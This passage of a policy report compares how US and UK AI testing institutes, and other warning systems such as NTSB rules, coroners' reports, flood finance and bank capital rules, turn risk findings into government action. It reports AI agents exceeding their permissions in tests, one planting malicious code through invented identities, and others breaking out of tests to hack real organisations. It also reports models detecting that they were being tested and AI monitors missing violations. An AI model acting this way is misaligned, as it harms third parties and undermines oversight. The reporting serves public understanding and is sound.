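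CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress. In 2026 it also had half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brought its budget to about $15 million. It has about 30 staff. By Transformer's count, Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, mostly because it left out the loan.

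Neither CAISI nor AISI can force companies to hand over models or officials to listen, but AISI seems to have more standing with both companies and officials. Its findings feed into British regulators' work, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's June models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that it could not discuss. Transformer says CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

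CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Fall left after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director (Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had no permanent director.

A bill in the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most the chamber's spending rules allow. Another draft would authorise $100 million. The money would help, and legal status would make it harder for the White House to sideline the centre, but neither would have put Fall in the room on 12 June.

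### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody can read

On 26 June, two weeks after the ban, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, as the government had asked. OpenAI told officials which partners it had chosen, and said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

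The delay to OpenAI's model is better evidence than the Anthropic ban that a government will hold back a model made by a domestic company it likes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit the week before. But the delay lasted less than two weeks, and nobody published a test result to explain either the limit or its removal. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the process in the executive order.

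In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the order had called for, but did not publish it. Late that month, people at AI companies told CNN they were still unsure which models it covered. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for details. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But it objects that when the rules are secret, nobody can tell whether a decision was made for security or as a favour or punishment.

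In September, after several companies had disclosed that their AI systems had broken out of tests and hacked real organisations, Trump asked developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor them. In October he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy. That month the White House planned to move three senior officials from CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

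Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI's officials were reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both could happen. CAISI's results had little influence in June partly because its director was not among the people deciding, and the move might fix that. But if a tester answers to the decision-makers and does not publish its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether those findings change to suit the decision-makers.

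### The case for secrecy

Officials have a legitimate argument for keeping test results private. A detailed report on how a model's safeguards fail would help attackers, and a precise account of models' hacking abilities would help foreign governments choose which one to steal. Testing may also draw on classified knowledge, for example to check whether a model can reveal state secrets. For these reasons, the executive order classified the benchmarking of hacking skills and gave the NSA control over who sees the results.

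In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, Budd praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that adversaries might steal American technology, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on such work and that CAISI's public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models. By August, OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That month, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

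Security is a much better reason to withhold methods and details than to withhold conclusions. In June the government could have said whether CAISI thought the flaw in Fable 5 was serious, and attackers would have learned nothing useful. Because it did not, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commerce Department followed its testers' advice, went against it or never asked for it.

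## The UK government and its AI Security Institute

Britain's AISI publishes many of its results, whereas officials in Washington told CAISI to stop publishing. Outsiders can therefore compare what AISI found with what ministers then did. The best example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. By 16 April, AISI had tested the model and reported the results, and two ministers had written to UK business leaders.

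### What the tests found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

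Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attack needs dozens of steps in a row. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

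Ten attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. This uncertainty matters less to a defender because attackers can try again. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time, and at 7% they would do so about half the time. In a real network, though, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, which the simulation did not penalize.

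AISI acknowledged that its test network had no active defenders and little of the protective software that companies often use, and that the testers had told Mythos Preview to attack and given it network access. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

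Other limits mean the tests may have understated the danger. AISI capped how much computing Mythos Preview could use on each attempt, and the results were still improving at the cap. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which covers the computers that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack a factory.

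Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI ran both simulations on a newer version of Mythos in May. The new version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by that much roughly a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

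Sceptics thought that Anthropic had oversold Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their arguments, which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. This is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, and also a reason to repair weak systems, since restricting one model would not protect them.

### Advice, coordination and rules

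On 15 April, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, sent a letter to business leaders. In *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they wrote that the most serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, and that new models could now do work that used to need rare expertise. In a separate letter in the *Financial Times*, Richard Horne, who runs the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, urged organisations to raise their basic standards (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026).

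AISI's own advice was to install security updates regularly, control who has access to systems and keep proper logs. That fits the test results, which showed a danger mainly to organisations that neglect these things.

The Bank of England convened a meeting that concluded the financial sector was "prepared". The chancellor told banks to brace for a major security event, according to Ritchie in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Both statements could be right, since a bank can be ready for an attack it expects. But nobody can check whether banks are "prepared" without knowing which attacks they could withstand, and for how long. In late November the Bank was still warning about risks from frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

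On 28 April Kendall said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and that it would publish best practice on evaluating models in July (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

| Kind of response | What the government did | Whom it obliged to act |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The ministers' letter, Horne's letter and AISI's security tips | Nobody |
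| Coordination | The Bank of England's meeting and the plan to work with other countries | Nobody |
| Binding rules | Nothing new. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers had announced in 2024, was still not law in early December | Nobody yet |

The government had no rule requiring a hospital or water company to fix known weaknesses by a certain date in response to AISI's findings. It also did not require developers to submit models for testing or delay releases.

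Advice can still be the right response, because it costs almost nothing and so is worth giving under the cost-loss rule even if it prevents very little harm. It probably does prevent little. An open letter to every business leader in the country is likely to have less effect than the research briefings that moved about one Brazilian municipality in ten to act, because no particular recipient has to reply.

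### Did anyone change what they did?

There is little evidence that British organisations acted on the April warnings. Good evidence would be data on how quickly firms installed security updates before and after the letter, or on how many joined Cyber Essentials, the NCSC's scheme for basic protections.

In late November, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take services offline. The government said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

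This doesn't show that the department had ignored the advice. A strong attacker can still succeed against a well-defended organisation, and a count of attacks depends on what attackers do and how many victims recognise the use of AI. But the attack makes the missing count of compliant departments more important. If ministers can't say which departments had followed the April advice by November, they can't tell whether the advice was inadequate or departments failed to follow it.

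### Why ministers listen to the institute

AISI is part of the government, so officials don't have to wonder whether its warnings are meant to attract donations or customers. It is also much better funded than CAISI.

The AI Security Institute's senior staff have been close to the top of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advised Keir Starmer on AI when he was prime minister. The institute also lists Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as its interim director before Henry de Zoete took over. Leung told The Star in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that what kept her awake at night was how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond to it.

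AISI also repeats its tests, which gives ministers a trend they can follow instead of scores that only a specialist could interpret. It measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The length nearly triples in a year at the slower rate and grows almost sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though it was unclear whether that was a new trend or a single jump. A year after the first estimate, the same series was part of the evidence the prime minister saw.

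Members of Parliament have had a harder time getting its attention. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete asking urgently for a meeting and complaining that nobody had confirmed its July request until that week. It is also no longer clear which minister is accountable for the institute. Its website still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the page for *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, an October speech by the AI minister, Narayan (2026), lists the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

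### Access by goodwill

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. He announced the institute that November.

For a while they cooperated closely. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with versions never released to the public and internal security information. The researchers looked for ways around its safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences because of what they found. This is better evidence of an evaluation changing conduct than anything British departments did after April, although the conduct was the developer's. In June 2026 a government minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a few organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their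 release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Less than three months later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the report caused concern in Whitehall. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Ticong found no stated reason for the refusal, and neither side had said whether AISI would get the model later.

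One possible reason is that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. But the same was true of its predecessor, Mythos 5, and AISI had been allowed to test that.

An earlier test had also gone wrong. Weeks before the launch, AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of its 122 test runs. The testers had switched off the model's hacking safeguards and given it internet access. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic accepted that both security controls and the model's behaviour had failed, paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its containment.

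If that is why Anthropic refused, it may have been trying to make testing safer, and a short pause would be reasonable. Even so, a tester that loses access to the next model after reporting an awkward result has a reason to report fewer such results.

The American government may also have been a factor, since Anthropic might hesitate to give its next model to a foreign government after the June export controls. This is only a guess, and AISI's access to Mythos 5 is evidence against it too.

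Britain could still test the model later, but by then the developer would find it harder to change the safeguards. In the meantime, outsiders had one fewer check on Anthropic's own results. The company found severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and warned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. That looks like a big improvement, which a government would want its own testers to confirm.

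Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the refusal in the Commons. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

### The letter of 29 November

On Sunday 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about a broader risk than hacking. AI companies now use their models to build the next ones, and the institute's directors warned that this could speed up AI progress while weakening people's ability to monitor it. They could not say how far the process would go, but it might end in *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds more capable AI with no human involvement.

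The evidence came partly from the companies and partly from AISI's tests. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, and the German blog post ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) give these figures:

- AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.
- Each OpenAI researcher directs, on average, almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own. At the start of the year it was half a day.
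- Anthropic has about 30,000 agents working at once on an internal platform. Its automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and people looked at about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.
- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's runs.
- When AISI used the same model to check another model's conduct, it missed 19% of the known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

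The last result is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to use AI to supervise AI. The checker did worse with more information, perhaps because the reasoning contained plausible excuses. People can't watch 30,000 agents, so companies have little choice but to use AI for much of the checking.

De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The published extracts contain no probability, so a minister would have to ask for one before applying the cost-loss rule. President Ford had the same problem with swine flu in 1976.

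Neither Faisal nor the Reuters report in The Straits Times mentions any request in the letter. Making no request would suit a research body, which leaves policy to ministers. It would also make the response harder to judge, because critics would have no request to hold the prime minister to.

Burnham answered within a day. He read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who question the prime minister on behalf of all the Commons committees, and called it the start of "a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He set out four principles: human control, transparency from developers, independent verification, and AI that serves the public good. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt them in an agreement called the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham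 Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would also call for developers to report incidents. That evening his office published a further letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

Burnham read the warning aloud and agreed with it, which is not uptake on its own, but he also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair himself. The committee is a change in what the government does, and it makes one very senior person answerable for what happens next. Nobody had that responsibility for the fire guidance before Grenfell.

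It is less certain that the letter caused any of this. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had happened the week before. Liam Byrne, the MP who raised the subject at the hearing, says his committee's report, published a fortnight earlier, had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted. Most likely Burnham was already planning to speak about AI, and the letter gave him an official finding to quote. If so, it may not have changed his mind about anything.

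His promises come with dates, and on 5 December none of them had fallen due.

| Due | What the government has promised |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 (expected) | A National Cyber Action Plan |
| Before 14 December 2026 | AISI's details of proposed international standards, in time for a G20 meeting in Miami |
| November 2027 | The G20 leaders' summit, where Burnham wants agreement on the compact |

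Burnham told the committee that the world could not wait until that summit to act. A law or a developer's firm commitment before then would therefore be a better sign of action than the compact. The committee's first decisions will also be worth watching, particularly any that go against a company's interests.

### Should the institute have legal powers?

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but has not done so. Ritchie argues that the dangers behind the promise were hypothetical until Mythos made them real. In a letter published by UK Parliament, MPs asked the government whether voluntary commitments are still enough after about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor.

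Asked whether voluntary commitments were insufficient, one minister replied that regulations already apply to AI at the point of use, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under legal requirements (Westminster Brief). These rules cover a bank that uses a model badly, but not a model that a developer uses only inside its own laboratory. According to ai-monitor, the most capable models now spend months inside developers' laboratories before any government tester sees them.

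The case against giving AISI legal powers is mostly about trust. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to make engineers explain early and frankly where they think the safeguards are weak. Anthropic shared unfinished safeguards and security details with people who could not punish it. If they could fine it or block a release, its lawyers would probably insist on reading everything first. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

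This argument is reasonable, but it became weaker in September, when trust did not get AISI access to the model. Banks also tell supervisors a great deal even though supervisors can punish them, and the Federal Reserve had plenty of information about Silicon Valley Bank. Anthropic accepted in June that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, which makes it harder to believe that any such law would end its cooperation.

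Giving the institute the power to compel access would not be enough on its own. The SEC could demand Madoff's records and still missed his fraud. Such a power would help produce warnings, but someone in government would still have to believe them and act on them.

A sensible compromise would be to require companies by law to give AISI access, and to have a different body enforce the requirement. AISI's staff could then keep working with engineers as they do now, while a regulator dealt with any company that refused. But the regulator would depend on AISI to report problems, and AISI might hesitate to report a company whose help it needed.

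A harder problem for any British law is that most of the leading developers are American, and Britain's main threat against them is to keep their products out of the British market. That threat would have been useless in September, when Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States and had no British sales of the model to lose. To reach a model like that, Britain would need an agreement with the US government, or a rule that made a company's other British business depend on access to its unreleased models. Such a rule would go much further than anything ministers have proposed, and a company might respond by leaving Britain.

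## Rules that require an answer to a warning

A government can commit in advance to acting on a warning. It can promise to reply by a deadline, set aside money to be released when a flood is forecast, or specify what must happen to a bank that is running out of capital. Such arrangements have been used in transport safety, flood relief and banking for long enough that their weaknesses are well known.

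### A duty to respond

A *duty to respond* is a legal requirement that the recipient of a warning say, by a deadline, what it will do and why. One of the best-known examples applies to recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The board cannot order anyone to follow them. The Department of Transportation and its agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), have most of the power to make rules.

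Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each National Transportation Safety Board recommendation in writing within 90 days. The answer must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for anything it adopts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The board publishes every recommendation and reply in a free online database. Each year the secretary must also give Congress a list of the airline safety recommendations that the department has accepted but not finished, and explain any missed deadlines. Nobody had to explain the delays in rewriting the fire guidance before the Grenfell Tower fire.

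The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists an acceptance rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The rate varies so little that it is probably cumulative, in which case one bad year would barely change it. More recently, the FAA said in a fact sheet, quoted by Pimentel in the magazine *Flying*, that it and the NTSB "agree on a course of action about 80 percent of the time".

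It is hard to say how much of this the deadline explains. The duty dates from 1975, so these figures include no earlier period for comparison. Federal agencies carry out about three-quarters of GAO's recommendations, which suggests that persistent follow-up may matter as much as a legal deadline. The board's recommendations also usually follow an accident the public has heard about.

The law sets a deadline for the department to reply to a recommendation, but the department sets its own timetable for carrying out those it agrees to. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that agencies eventually adopt most of the board's recommendations, but that hundreds wait for years while officials debate whether the safety benefit is worth the cost. After a military helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, board member Todd Inman said that several hundred aviation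 recommendations were open.

Coroners in England and Wales also issue warnings that require an answer. If an investigation into a death reveals something likely to cause more deaths, the coroner must report it to a person or body with the power to act. The recipient must reply within 56 days unless the coroner grants an extension. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Response to a Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022), the reply must describe the action taken or planned, or explain why the recipient proposes none. The Chief Coroner publishes most reports and replies.

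For years, recipients of a coroner's report on preventing future deaths could ignore it with little risk of embarrassment. Since the end of 2024, the Chief Coroner has named those who fail to reply. *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) collects the lists.

| Replies due | Reports on the list |
|---|---|
| 1 January to 13 December 2024 | 25 |
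| 14 December 2024 to 13 June 2025 | 12 |
| 14 June to 12 December 2025 | 9 |
| 13 December 2025 to 14 June 2026 | 3 |

Coroners issued roughly 700 reports in 2024, so between 3% and 4% went unanswered. The lists of unanswered reports include only cases that coroners' offices have confirmed, so the true share may be higher. The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for the law on coroners, or its prison service appears in 10 of the first 25 cases and in none of the 24 since. Publishing the names probably contributed to this drop, since the law had not changed.

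But the lists track only whether recipients replied, and a reply can be worthless. Eric Pickles answered the Lakanal House coroner on time, so he would not have appeared on any list. No one has a legal duty to check whether recipients keep their promises. *The limits of PFD Reports* (2026), by the law firm Hill Dickinson, notes that coroners are issuing more reports but that the reports' effect is unclear. Another law firm, TLT, warns that the system could become "a procedural formality".

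The NTSB has an advantage over coroners here because it is a permanent body that follows up its own recommendations, while a coroner moves on to the next inquest.

### Money released by a forecast

After a flood, aid agencies usually have to assess the damage, find the families affected and raise money, so cash often arrives two or three months later. Forecast-based finance moves that work to before the flood. The agencies agree on the forecast that will trigger action, the sum to pay and the households to receive it. Monnier and colleagues want something similar for conflict prevention, with "clear thresholds for action" and agreed procedures between agencies.

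The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, runs such a scheme along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, set out its two triggers:

- *Readiness.* A European forecasting system gives a chance of more than 50%, up to 15 days ahead, that the river's flow over three days will pass a level it reaches about once in five years. The UN's emergency fund then releases the first money, and agencies send out warnings and supplies.
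- *Action.* Bangladesh's own forecasters expect the water to rise 0.85 metres above the government's trigger level, and the European system shows the flow holding steady or rising for at least three days. The agency then sends cash to people's phones.

The early trigger costs little and can be wrong without much harm. The later one commits most of the money, when the forecast is better. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the 1976 swine flu program should have separated manufacturing the vaccine from injecting it in much the same way.

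The scheme's first large trial, in 2020, was fast. The UN approved the plan on 26 June, the readiness trigger released money on 4 July, and the action trigger followed on 11 July. Within five days, almost 23,000 households had their cash, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. The payments were about $53 per household, roughly $1.2 million in all. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* reports that this was 100 days sooner than in the 2019 floods.

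The Center for Global Development's *Cash Before Calamity* reports that cash recipients were 52% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood than similar households that got nothing. That comparison mainly measures the value of having cash. To test whether early cash is better than the same cash later, Christian and colleagues ran an experiment during the 2024 floods. They randomly divided 300 Bangladeshi villages into three groups, and every registered household received 5,000 taka ($41), about 39% of a month's minimum food budget. The first group's payments began two days before the flood peaked, and the others waited one or two months. They had run a similar experiment in 138 villages in Nepal in 2022, with $115 a household.

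Across both countries, households paid early scored 6.8% lower on an index of desperate measures such as skipping meals, and the share with an acceptable diet was 4.2 percentage points higher. In Bangladesh they also borrowed 17% less. The other groups caught up once they were paid but did not overtake the early group, so early payment meant a few weeks of less hunger and no loss afterwards. The gain was modest, but it came from a transfer of the same size.

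The experiment did not measure the cost of a wrong forecast. In every group, the agency had chosen the households before the flood, so the results don't show how many early payments would go to people who stayed dry, or how many flooded families a forecast would miss. A false alarm is fairly cheap here because the money still reaches poor people. C in the cost-loss rule is therefore low, and acting on a 50% chance is easy to defend. Taking a popular product off the market over a false alarm would waste far more.

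Floods also suit this design because forecasters can check their predictions against decades of river levels. Setting the threshold still takes judgement. Nepal's scheme requires a 70% chance, but of a much more common flood that happens about once every two years.

### Action without an official's decision

American bank regulators used to decide case by case how hard to press a weak bank. In 1991 GAO examined 72 cases and found that regulators should have been more aggressive in 37 of them. That year Congress passed a law requiring *prompt corrective action*, under which a bank's condition largely determines what its regulators must do.

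The law is based on a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses and is roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of the deposit insurer's enforcement manual, defines five capital categories using several ratios. The simplest is the leverage ratio, which is capital as a share of assets.

| Category | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|
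| Well capitalised | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | A recovery plan within 45 days, no dividends, limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Limits on executives' pay, and usually an order to raise capital |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter measure of capital | A halt to payments on some debts after 60 days, and normally closure or sale within 90 |

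Suppose a bank has $10 billion of assets and $500 million of capital, a ratio of 5%. If it writes off $200 million of bad loans, it has $300 million of capital and $9.8 billion of assets. Its ratio is then about 3.1%, and it must produce a recovery plan. Another $110 million of losses brings the ratio just below 2%. Losing about 3% of its assets has taken the bank from the safest category to the one in which regulators have to close or sell it. The categories are close together, so a bank that is failing quickly may spend very little time in each.

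The rule is less automatic than its reputation suggests. Regulators can still choose among several penalties for a significantly undercapitalised bank, skip the usual ones if they decide those would not help, and delay a closure. But since 1991 they have had to justify leniency rather than severity.

Prompt corrective action has a poor record. More than 300 insured banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never been through the process. The comparison leaves out banks that recovered because the rule made them raise capital, so it doesn't show how many failures the rule prevented. But it suggests that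 the rule was not achieving its main purpose, which is to close failing banks while they can still pay their depositors.

The main reason is that a bank's capital falls when it records a loss, which usually happens well after trouble starts with its loans, earnings or managers. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed, because the rules let it exclude most of the fall in its bonds' value from its capital.

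*Fixing prompt corrective action* proposes a trigger based on a bank's bad loans instead. According to American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels*, Patrick Parkinson, then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, conceded that the existing rule did not protect the insurance fund but valued it for making regulators close hopeless banks promptly.

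The rule is meant to make regulators act, but GAO has warned since the 1990s that its triggers come too late, and neither regulators nor Congress have acted on that warning. In 2013 the regulators formed a working group to consider other triggers, and two years later it was still considering them. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) asked Congress to require triggers based on factors such as interest rate risk and poor management, and by February 2026 Congress had not acted. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its own criteria for getting tougher with a bank.

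### The European Union's AI rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing a legal process for turning AI risk findings into decisions. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

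The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, require changes, and restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) summarises these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Britain's AISI has none of these powers.

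The AI Office has no general deadline for acting on an incident report, but it does have one for warnings from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts appointed on 1 June 2026. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU and a simple majority of its members votes to send one (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

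Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule that the office must process a complete alert within two weeks and decide whether to use its powers. If it decides not to, it must close the alert.

This is a real deadline, but it is weaker than the NTSB's for three reasons. The article does not require the office to give reasons for closing an alert, or to publish anything. The clock starts only when the alert is complete, and the office can stop it by asking the panel for more information, a common way for officials to put off a decision. And under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but is not obliged to.

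On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). AISI has about three times as many.

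The warnings may not arrive through the official route, either. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (quoted in a Chinese business news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高, 2026).

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, which also earn more than $500 million a year. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of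 the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles it but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version that became law after negotiations with the governor has no such ban.

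| Rule | Who receives the finding | Must the recipient answer, and by when? | What power follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, scientific panel's alert | AI Office | Yes, it must open measures or close the alert within two weeks | Tests, required changes, restriction, fines |
| EU, developer's incident report | AI Office | No | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | No | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
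| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

Both state laws put all the deadlines on the company. If a developer tells California that its model can do something very dangerous, the state must keep the report confidential and include it in an anonymised annual summary, but it has almost no other duties. Developers can be fined for failing to report, making false statements or breaking their own published safety framework. A developer that reports a frightening result accurately and on time has complied, and the state gains no power to delay the model.

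SB 53 contains one duty to respond to warnings, and it applies to companies. A large developer must let employees report dangers anonymously, and must give each person who reports one a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done. A government office that receives a developer's warning has no similar obligation.

At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 sets up only voluntary testing before release and requires no agency to respond to the results.

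### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

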